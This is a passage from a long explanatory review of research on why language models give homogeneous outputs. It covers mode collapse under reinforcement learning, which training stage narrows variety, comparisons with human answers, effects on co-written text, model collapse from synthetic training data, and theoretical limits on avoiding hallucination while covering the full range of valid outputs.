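If the reference model gives answers a and b equal probability, a's reward is 0.1 higher, and the penalty weight β is 0.001, a common setting according to the paper, then a ends up e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable as b, and b effectively never appears. A scoring model will nearly always give two good stories slightly different rewards, so with such a weak penalty the best solution is to write only the higher-scoring one.

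When a checker gives every right answer a reward of 1, the last factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. If one correct proof was 15 times as probable as another before training, it stays 15 times as probable afterwards, whatever the value of β. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) separately proves the same result. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" suits this case less well, because keeping the starting proportions doesn't narrow the range of right answers. Training just won't make a neglected answer more common relative to a popular one.

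In practice, training can narrow the output even when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number in the right format. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. Under the formula, the starting proportions should have survived, so the narrowing seems to go further than the formula implies.

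*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes this pressure. A model that always answers 1 receives the same average reward as one that mixes 1 and 2, so maximising reward does not preserve the mixture. Training also favours the more common answer, because a standard step raises an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If 1 has a probability of 0.6, 2 has 0.2 and badly formatted answers have 0.2, the average reward is 0.8, and the score of 1 rises three times as much as the score of 2 (0.6 × 0.2 against 0.2 × 0.2). The penalty would eventually undo this, but a weak one acts slowly.

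GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving good answers a bonus when the reference model rarely produces them. With β at 0.01, an answer that starts out 15 times less probable than another needs a bonus of 0.01 × ln 15, or about 0.027, to become equally probable. With the bonus, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In open-ended chat, the average number of clearly different answers rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 with one version of the method and 4.6 with another, but a measure of variety in meaning didn't improve.

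Some researchers attribute the narrowing to the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) holds that this makes a model settle on one peak of the target instead of covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this is true of models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, but that a flexible model can match both. If the reward and β define a target with only one peak, approximating it better won't add a second.

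### "Time is a river"

These arguments concern stages of training that use rewards or ratings. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowing starts before them. They gave 100 open-ended requests to four models at each stage of post-training, sampled 50 answers to each request and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
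|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any rating had influenced the model. The requests that drew the most uniform answers at that point were largely the same ones that did so later. Preference training then removed about a third of the variety left in the two Tülu models, measured as the distance of their similarity scores from 1. For those models, Fortier and colleagues understate the later changes by calling them modest.

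The high starting figures could mean that fine-tuning causes the similarity or that it exposes something already in the base model. To distinguish these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), so the model had learned only a format. It still produced metaphors comparing time to a river in about half of its 100 samples. It also tended to compare nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more.

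One example per topic was then added to the training data. When the example used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the samples. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as comparing time to a sandwich, had no effect, even though the model was trained on each example 14 times.

Fine-tuning can introduce a pattern as well as amplify one, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify. In their own follow-up, the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, so an unusual idea could easily appear that many times.

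Larger amounts of one-sided data can reverse a model's preference. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour the same side every time in everyday decisions between two values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to the group. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. Preference training and reinforcement learning from human feedback had similar effects. The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched that side.

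The best evidence for Fortier and colleagues' view comes from base models, which have had no post-training. Given the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama produced varied continuations, including a rubber band and a worm. When the words "Sure! Happy to help." came before the prompt, 87% of its metaphors used a river. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly produced a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of samples. Including three well-known metaphors in the prompt also led to the river and the thief. In a further test that used three less conventional metaphors, the river and the thief together fell to 29% of samples.

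This resembles the home cooks example because the opening words select a kind of writer who is more predictable than the corpus as a whole. But it doesn't show that the model is matching the corpus. Fortier and colleagues didn't analyse the training corpora in detail, and in a preliminary check, frequency in the corpus alone didn't predict the favourites. They suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining text may have contained more instructions and answers. If chatbots wrote some of that text, part of the narrowness in a base model may come from the post-training of earlier models.

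Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, likewise attributes sameness mainly to models amplifying dominant patterns in their training data, and secondarily to post-training. The paper's evidence includes love stories in which Claude 3.5 Haiku made a nurse a woman by default. That experiment tested only a finished chatbot, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

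### Which stage narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety after each stage of training, using the same kind of measure on Tülu 3 70B, one of the models that Fortier and colleagues used. On poems, variety was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Fine-tuning removed more (24.6 points against 10), but preference training nearly halved what remained, so the same results can be used to blame either stage. *Verbalized Sampling* emphasises the second drop and treats the first as an unavoidable loss in teaching a model to follow instructions.

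The data at each stage also matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 15 tasks to follow two versions of Olmo 3 7B through the same three stages. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two related teacher models. Fine-tuning for the Instruct version began from the fine-tuned Think model and used a wider range of sources.

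| Share of the base model's variety left | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% |

Think lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, so preference training had little left to remove. Instruct regained some variety when it was fine-tuned on broader data, then lost much of it in preference training. These results are evidence against the idea that one method always causes the loss. They also explain why earlier studies disagreed, including one by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found the steepest drop at preference training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same developers.

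Reinforcement learning slightly increased the Think version's variety and slightly reduced the Instruct version's. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from next-token training to reinforcement learning, skipping the other two stages. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. None of this training used a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the results don't directly test GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, but they do show that rewarding correct answers need not remove most of a model's variety.

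Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to compare a chatbot with. A base model given a plain prompt writes varied metaphors, which makes fine-tuning look like the cause of the sameness. But after the words "Sure! Happy to help.", the same base model calls time a river in 87% of samples. By comparison, the version that Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned on the metaphor format looks varied, with a river in about half its samples. The more useful standard would be what people write when asked for a metaphor about time. Perhaps most of them would also choose a river, but these studies of training stages didn't collect people's answers.

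Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people, using opinion surveys and programming problems. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers do, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. On the surveys, three of the four chatbots tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth's was close to 1. For the programming problems, they measured similarity instead of exact matches. Two models gave less varied answers than people and two gave more varied ones, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

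The models were then fine-tuned on human answers. After about 3,000 survey answers, all the typical ratios were within 10% of 1. On the programming problems, the ratios moved closer to 1 whether they started above or below it. Fine-tuning on a small sample can leave a model's answers too uniform or too varied. If people split evenly between two answers and a model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, two of its answers match 52% of the time instead of 50%. If people split 90 to 10 and the model has only reached 70 to 30, two of its answers match 58% of the time instead of 82%. One model that started close to the human level became much too uniform after a little fine-tuning, then recovered with more data.

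This result is compatible with the sandwich experiment, in which the model saw one invented metaphor per topic instead of thousands of real answers. It is evidence against the suggestion that next-token training inevitably produces uniform answers, because supervised fine-tuning corrected the uniformity using the same loss. The correction requires many human answers to the same kind of question. Surveys and programming sites have collected such answers, but large collections of metaphors about time are rare.

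## How much variety is lost, and what follows for writers and later models

To judge whether chatbots' answers are too uniform, researchers need a measure of how alike the answers are and something to compare them with. The usual measure relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

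cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Averaging the scores over all pairs of answers gives one figure for homogeneity, but it doesn't show what the answers have in common. Two cover letters may score highly because they make the same argument, or only because both are cover letters.

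Researchers can also label each answer with its main idea and count the ideas. The effective number of ideas is e^H, where H is the entropy of the labels. For the 70 bakers who wrote "warm" and the 30 who wrote "cool", it is e^0.61, or 1.84, compared with 2 for an even split. This count depends on whether the labeller treats a river and a stream as one idea or two. Asking for one-word answers and looking for exact matches avoids this, but one-word answers can't be used to measure variety in plot or style.

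### The "hivemind" and its missing baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and sampled 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, while answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same request were nearly as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

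Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this reference makes the effect look much larger than it is, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them. Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, and 20% or 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Among all same-request pairs in the original study, 61.2% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models were therefore repeating themselves, but pairs scored above 0.8 only two or three times as often as under a fair baseline.

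Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's main example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, about rivers and weavers. In the original answers available to them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river. This refutes the description of two clusters, but the answers still varied little. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so the example favoured the original argument.

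Third, they dispute the original study's view that users can't fix the problem through sampling settings alone. That view rested on one sampling method, which they argue had never been shown to increase variety. Changing the prompt did more. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety across all the models rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Evidently, an embedding measure can rise a lot when the wording changes more than the ideas do.

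The most important criticism is that the original study collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does the same might be matching human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people but didn't use the responses because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) uses a better source, OpenAssistant, which is a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The researchers took 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

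The fairest comparison, between different models and different people, gives a gap of 0.093. The gap of 0.200 between one model and several people is more relevant to readers who used to hear from many people and now consult a single chatbot. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but length probably doesn't explain the larger gap, because with a second embedding model it was 0.143 for the full answers and 0.134 when the researchers cut them all to 500 characters. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The study didn't test commercial models, and three human answers per prompt give only a rough idea of how much people vary.

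### Oaks, serendipity and Elara

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured variety without embeddings by asking models for single words. An October 2026 version covers 105 models, which were asked to name one member of each of 95 categories and, in a separate prompt, to pick any word. Most models answered each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.

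For 20 of the categories, Parikh had older data on the first example American students gave. The most common answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among students. For instance, only 31% of students began their list of trees with an oak. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 8.9 for people and 2.2 for models, counting only each model's most frequent answer. The comparison is not exact, because the students were writing lists and did so in about 2004, but the procedure alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

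Parikh also tested whether models simply choose the most common words, and found that they don't. The top answer was the most frequent word in only 14 categories. Its average share was 63%, but would have been 12% if models chose words in proportion to their frequency. This is weaker evidence about whether models match their corpus, because the relevant frequency is how often people name an oak when asked for a tree, which counts of the word "oak" don't measure.

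Asking for something unusual adds less variety than one might expect, because models also have typical answers to that request. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, compared with four when asked for any fruit, but 44% of the answers were "durian".

Models also lack variety in the names they give fictional characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. "Elara" was among the five most common names in all four languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies born in France.

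Telling models to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect. Banning each model's 20 most-used names cut collisions between familiar names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but collisions between other names reached 1.4%, the highest figure for any method. Google's Gemma began naming its characters Hemlock. Under the ban, the share of characters in English stories whose names appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

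Keeping a running count of names worked much better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names, and software rejected any names that had already appeared too often. This lowered the collision probability to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the list of proposals, much as asking for several jokes at once made jokes more varied. The researchers don't claim that the method also makes plots more varied.

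### What happens to people's writing

Most people who write with a chatbot don't publish its first draft unchanged, so uniform model output doesn't necessarily make their work equally uniform. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* by asking 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group had no help, one could ask GPT-4 for a single idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had help.

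In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from a language model were rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book, than unaided stories. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test. The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are small, about a tenth of the range among unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using the tool while readers as a group get a narrower selection.

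Some figures from related research are much larger, but they compare human writing with a model's writing, rather than people writing with and without a model's help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective variety as GPT-4's essays.

Two newer trials let people use a chatbot as they liked. For *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) recruited 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write product pitches, half of them with access to GPT-5 Mini. Most of those with access asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". People then revised the drafts, and the final texts were much closer in variety to unaided writing, though still more alike on most measures.

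Jo and Raghavan also offered half the participants bonuses for originality and the other half for quality. Among those with a chatbot, the originality bonus led to more varied pitches. The difference for stories was similar but not statistically significant. People offered the originality bonus kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text, and their writing scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The loss of variety therefore depends partly on what writers have to gain from standing out. Doshi and Hauser's experiment couldn't show this because it didn't pay participants for performance.

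The stage at which people contribute also matters. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a person or a model at each stage. Readers rated stories from all-model chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the all-model stories varied less. Adding one human planner increased variety without lowering the creativity ratings. The added variety survived the later stages because models tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a story. A human reviser also increased variety but lowered the ratings.

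For images, by contrast, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that creators who used image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't, and that more of them did so after the open-source Stable Diffusion appeared. This doesn't directly contradict the writing experiments, because a community can add new ideas while its typical works grow more alike.

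### Models in place of survey respondents

Some researchers use models to simulate people's answers to surveys. The simulated answers need the right amount of disagreement as well as the right average. Suppose they have the correct average but only half the standard deviation of real ones. A sample of 100 simulated answers would then seem as precise as a sample of 400 real ones, and differences between groups would look twice as large relative to the variation within each group.

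In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models answered questions about emotions as people from several cultures. The spread of their answers didn't match people's for any culture, and the mismatch was greatest for Americans, whom one might expect models to imitate best. Answers from different models had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other but only 0.47 with people's. The variation didn't shrink everywhere, since two models' answers about friendly feelings varied at least as much as people's when they answered as Mexicans or Chileans. Hu and colleagues describe a more extreme case from earlier research, in which models gave almost the same answer every time to questions about politics and morality.

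A base model may be a better starting point for simulating people than an instruction-tuned one. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models continued Reddit conversations with much more variety than their instruction-tuned versions. Letting a tuned model choose among a base model's candidate replies kept most of that variety. But the added variety may not match how real people differ, so a simulated survey still needs to be checked against real answers.

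### When generated text becomes training text

Later models train partly on text from earlier ones, because chatbot text spreads across the web and developers also generate training text on purpose. Some of what one model leaves out may therefore be missing from the next. Suppose a pattern occurs in 1% of human texts. A random sample of 100 texts contains no example with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn the pattern. If the pattern survives, it can still disappear from the sample that this model generates for the next model. The chance that it is lost is about 0.53 after two rounds and more than 0.8 after ten.

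Chance removes the rarest material first, even in real corpora, which are far larger than this. In a million texts, a pattern with a share of 1% will practically never vanish by chance, but one that occurs on average once in a million texts has the same 0.37 probability of being absent.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model only on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text by searching for probable continuations, which favours typical text even before any rare text is lost by chance.

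Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that human text stays on the web when generated text arrives. They proved, for a simple statistical model, that the squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, the squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's. The random error from round i affects only 1/i of the data, so it adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first round did, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6. Small language models that wrote children's stories behaved similarly.

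This is a good answer to the problem of random error, but a preference for typical text pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose that 30% of human texts say "cool" and 70% say "warm", and that each model learns these shares exactly but generates text at a temperature of 0.5. The share of "cool" in the training text then depends on what happens to the human texts:

| Training text in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 9 |
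|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's text | 15.5% | 3.3% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Everything so far, plus an equal batch from the latest model | 22.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Half human text, half the latest model's | 22.8% | 19.0% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Accumulating the text slows the loss of variety but doesn't stop it, because the share written by humans keeps shrinking. Keeping that share fixed does stop the loss, but at a level well below the original 30%.

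Another theoretical paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), showed that even a small fixed share of flawed generated data can prevent a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't conflict with the bound of 1.64, which limits how much errors grow but doesn't imply that more data can remove them. People use "collapse" for both unlimited growth in errors and a failure to improve with more data.

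By 2026, developers were training models on large amounts of generated text, which suggests that a large amount is not always ruinous. Synthetic text made up about two thirds of the largest K2 model's main pretraining run, for example. If each generation of models were losing variety, newer releases should give more conventional answers. Parikh found this trend in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but several recent Claude models gave less conventional answers, and there was no clear overall trend among models of the same tier. These results are only weak evidence about the effect of generated text, because developers changed much else between releases.

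The evidence about particular habits is more specific. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that other researchers traced one open model's tendency to write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Parikh looked for the source of "serendipity" in OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its training data. The base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, an invented tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity". These examples may not be the cause of the habit, but if they are, keeping the human text in pretraining wouldn't remove it.

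## Why avoiding errors and covering the full range conflict

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and has to produce more numbers of the same kind. Repeating those four is safe but produces nothing new. Adding 10 and 12 is right if the rule is "all even numbers" and wrong if the rule is "even numbers up to 8, then only multiples of 100". The examples fit both rules, so the learner can't tell which is correct. It has to either risk including invalid numbers or leave out numbers that may be valid.

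Theorists use "language" for any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences, the true statements or the even numbers. A model hallucinates if it produces a string outside the set, and it lacks breadth if it can't produce every string inside it. For a learner that sees only valid strings, reducing one fault can make the other worse.

### A game without corrections

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models the problem as a game. A learner and an opponent both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each containing infinitely many strings. The opponent secretly picks one language and presents its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually present every string. After each example, the learner must produce a string it hasn't seen. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate, but it gets no feedback on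 whether its outputs belong to the secret language. The learner wins if, from some point on, all its outputs are unseen strings from that language.

In Mark Gold's 1967 version of the game, the learner has to name the secret language. Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible except for very restricted lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the learner can always win their version.

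A learner may never stop making errors if it keeps the first candidate that fits the examples until an example contradicts it. If the first candidate is "all whole numbers" and the secret language is the even numbers, no example will ever contradict it, and the learner may produce odd numbers forever.

After t examples, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's more careful learner takes the first t candidates and discards those that don't fit the examples. Of the rest, it keeps each one that is contained in every fitting candidate before it. The candidates it keeps are nested, and it takes its next string from the last and smallest.

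To see why this works, suppose the secret language is seventh on the list. If one of the first six candidates doesn't contain all of the secret language, it drops out when the opponent presents a valid string it lacks. Once all such candidates are gone, the learner always keeps the seventh, and anything it keeps from further down the list lies inside the seventh, so all the learner's outputs are valid.

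The learner receives no signal that it has reached this point, so it may keep moving to smaller and smaller candidates. Suppose the list begins with "all even numbers", followed by "even numbers up to 8, then only multiples of 100", "even numbers up to 10, then only multiples of 100", and so on. Suppose also that the correct rule is "all even numbers" and the opponent presents them in order. After 2, 4, 6 and 8, the learner picks the rule with limit 8 and offers 100. After 10, it picks the rule with limit 10 and offers 100 again. Once the opponent has presented 100, the learner offers 200. It never makes a mistake, but it produces only one in 50 of the even numbers.

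### Covering everything

Unlike this learner, a language model has a whole set of strings that it could produce at any moment. On the same list, no learner can be sure that its set will eventually match the unseen valid strings exactly. The opponent presents 2, 4, 6 and 8, then 100, 200, 300 and so on. If the limit is 8, the learner must eventually drop 10 from its set. As soon as it does, the opponent presents 10 and returns to multiples of 100 until the learner drops 12, and so on. Over the whole game, the opponent presents every even number, so there was no limit, yet the learner kept dropping valid numbers. A learner that never drops 10 avoids this, but its set will always be wrong if the limit is 8.

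Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that the conflict is widespread and doesn't need a hostile opponent. Their result has four conditions:

- The true language is one of a list of candidates, which may be endless.
- The examples are independent random draws from a source that gives every valid string some probability and every invalid string none.
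- The list is one for which no learner can always win Gold's game, that is, eventually name the true language from valid examples alone.
- A program could determine whether the trained model is able to produce a given string. This holds for any model that writes one token at a time.

Under these conditions, no training method can ensure both that the probability of the model being able to produce anything invalid falls to zero as the number of examples grows, and that the probability of its being able to produce every unseen valid string rises to one. For any such list, some method achieves validity alone, and its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

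The result depends mostly on the third condition. Angluin showed that a list meets this condition unless every candidate has a finite set of telltale examples that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. "All even numbers" has no such set, because any finite collection of even numbers also fits a rule with a high enough limit.

The same researchers' follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), removes the fourth condition for the version with an opponent. Full coverage without errors is then possible exactly when the learner could also name the language. The paper also considers letting the learner miss a finite number of valid strings, which helps with some lists. Suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers" and, for each number, "all whole numbers except this one". A learner that leaves out only the smallest number it hasn't seen will eventually make no errors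 and miss at most one valid number. But this allowance doesn't help with the even numbers, where a learner that wrongly assumes a limit misses infinitely many, or with the regular languages in general, which are far simpler than any human language.

These results concern what a learner can produce at one moment, but over time it can cover much more. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a learner, found by Kleinberg and Wei, that makes only finitely many errors on any list and still produces at least half of the secret language. No learner can guarantee more, because the opponent may present the other half first.

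The even numbers show how this is possible. After each new example that isn't a multiple of 100, the learner offers the smallest even number that neither side has used. After a multiple of 100, it offers another unused multiple of 100. If there is a limit, the opponent eventually runs out of examples that aren't multiples of 100, so the learner stops making guesses that might be invalid. If there is no limit, all the guesses are valid.

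But accepting more errors doesn't always increase coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages, too large to put in a list, for which no learner can guarantee that it will cover more than a vanishing share of the secret language, no matter how many errors it makes.

### What invalid examples change

An invalid example can rule out a candidate language that is too broad, which valid examples cannot do. If the learner has seen 8 and then learns that 10 is invalid, only the rule with limit 8 remains. Gold proved that, for any list of candidate languages, a learner can eventually identify the right one if it sees every string correctly labelled as valid or invalid. It only has to guess the first candidate that fits all the labels so far, because some invalid string will eventually contradict any candidate that is too broad. It can then produce every valid string and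 no invalid ones, so the conflict disappears. Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same for random labelled examples.

They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. That is reasonable, but the theorem assumes labels that are always correct and eventually cover every string. The feedback developers usually get is much worse, since preference ratings cover a tiny sample and partly reflect raters' taste for familiar wording.

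Even a little feedback of the right kind can help, though. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies finite lists of candidate languages and lets the learner check whether a fixed number of strings are valid. One case concerns languages that a simple machine can check without ever returning to a state it has left. With a two-letter alphabet and five candidates, each needing a machine with at most four states, the paper's formula guarantees valid output after 2¹⁶ (65,536) different examples. Two truthful answers reduce this to 2¹⁰ (1,024). Both numbers are upper limits, so the real saving may be smaller, and the guarantee does not cover breadth.

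### If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider a world in which the examples reveal no rule. They start from Kalai and Vempala's theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate, and ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Since all the training statements count as true, a model that never innovates doesn't hallucinate.

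They prove that the reverse almost always holds too if there are at most K true statements, a tiny fraction of all possible statements, and if every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data.

The proof is short. Pick any unseen statement to which the model gives some probability, and let N be the number of unseen statements. At most K of them are true and all are equally likely to be, so the chance that this one is true is at most K/N. It follows that

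P(the model gives some probability to a false statement) ≥ 1 − K/N

With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, that is at least 0.999999. By a similar argument, the same numbers give at least a 99% chance that false statements receive at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to new statements.

The size of the training corpus affects this result only through N, and a million more examples would still leave nearly a trillion statements unseen. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's limit weakens as the corpus grows, which left open whether enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that still innovates, although more data may lead a model to innovate less.

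The argument depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a learner that has seen 2, 4, 6 and 8 would have no more reason to expect 10 than 7,305. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can produce new valid strings forever only because its candidate languages have structure, so examples give evidence about strings it hasn't seen.

The assumption nearly holds for facts like birthdays and what strangers ate for lunch. It fails for statements that follow rules, such as comparisons of numbers. A rewording of a true sentence is also much more likely to be true than a random string of words. The framework can't fully represent such rewordings because, under its definition, a statement is true only if the source of the training data could have produced it. A correct paraphrase that the source would never produce therefore counts as a hallucination.

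Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee becomes 1 − rK/N, which is still 0.999 in the example if r is 1,000. But the average unseen statement in the example has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true, so if even one is certain to be true, r must be at least a million and the guarantee falls to zero. The relaxed theorem therefore allows some unevenness, but it guarantees nothing if reasoning can establish that even one unseen statement is true.

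Their experiments don't test this weakness very hard. They trained simple word-counting models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then had a person and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The failure rate closely followed the share of texts that were new. But a current chatbot can write any number of new reviews that would pass.

### Deployed models

The theorems on full coverage depend on which strings a model can produce, however rarely it does so. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so under plain sampling a model can produce any string up to its length limit. It therefore has complete breadth and can make every possible error. Users care more about how often a model makes errors and how much of the valid range it produces in practice. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how much of a language a model must miss at a given error rate.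 They mention Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with GPT models on artificial grammars as a sign that models can combine fairly low error with fairly broad coverage.

The conflict also doesn't explain why chatbots compare time to a river. "Time is a thief" is just as valid, so avoiding it doesn't reduce a model's errors. Fine-tuning and preference training explain that kind of sameness much better. The theory fits factual questions better, since a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure makes fewer errors but also withholds some answers it would have got right.

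Unlike the examples in the game, real training text contains falsehoods and labelled mistakes. The falsehoods may do limited damage if they are few. Butoi and Cotterell show that, for some simple classes of language, k false examples raise the number of examples needed by at most k times the number of candidates. With five candidates, 100 false examples would add at most 500. Labelled mistakes, such as code in a forum post with a reply explaining why it fails, can act as invalid examples, but they cover only mistakes that someone wrote about.

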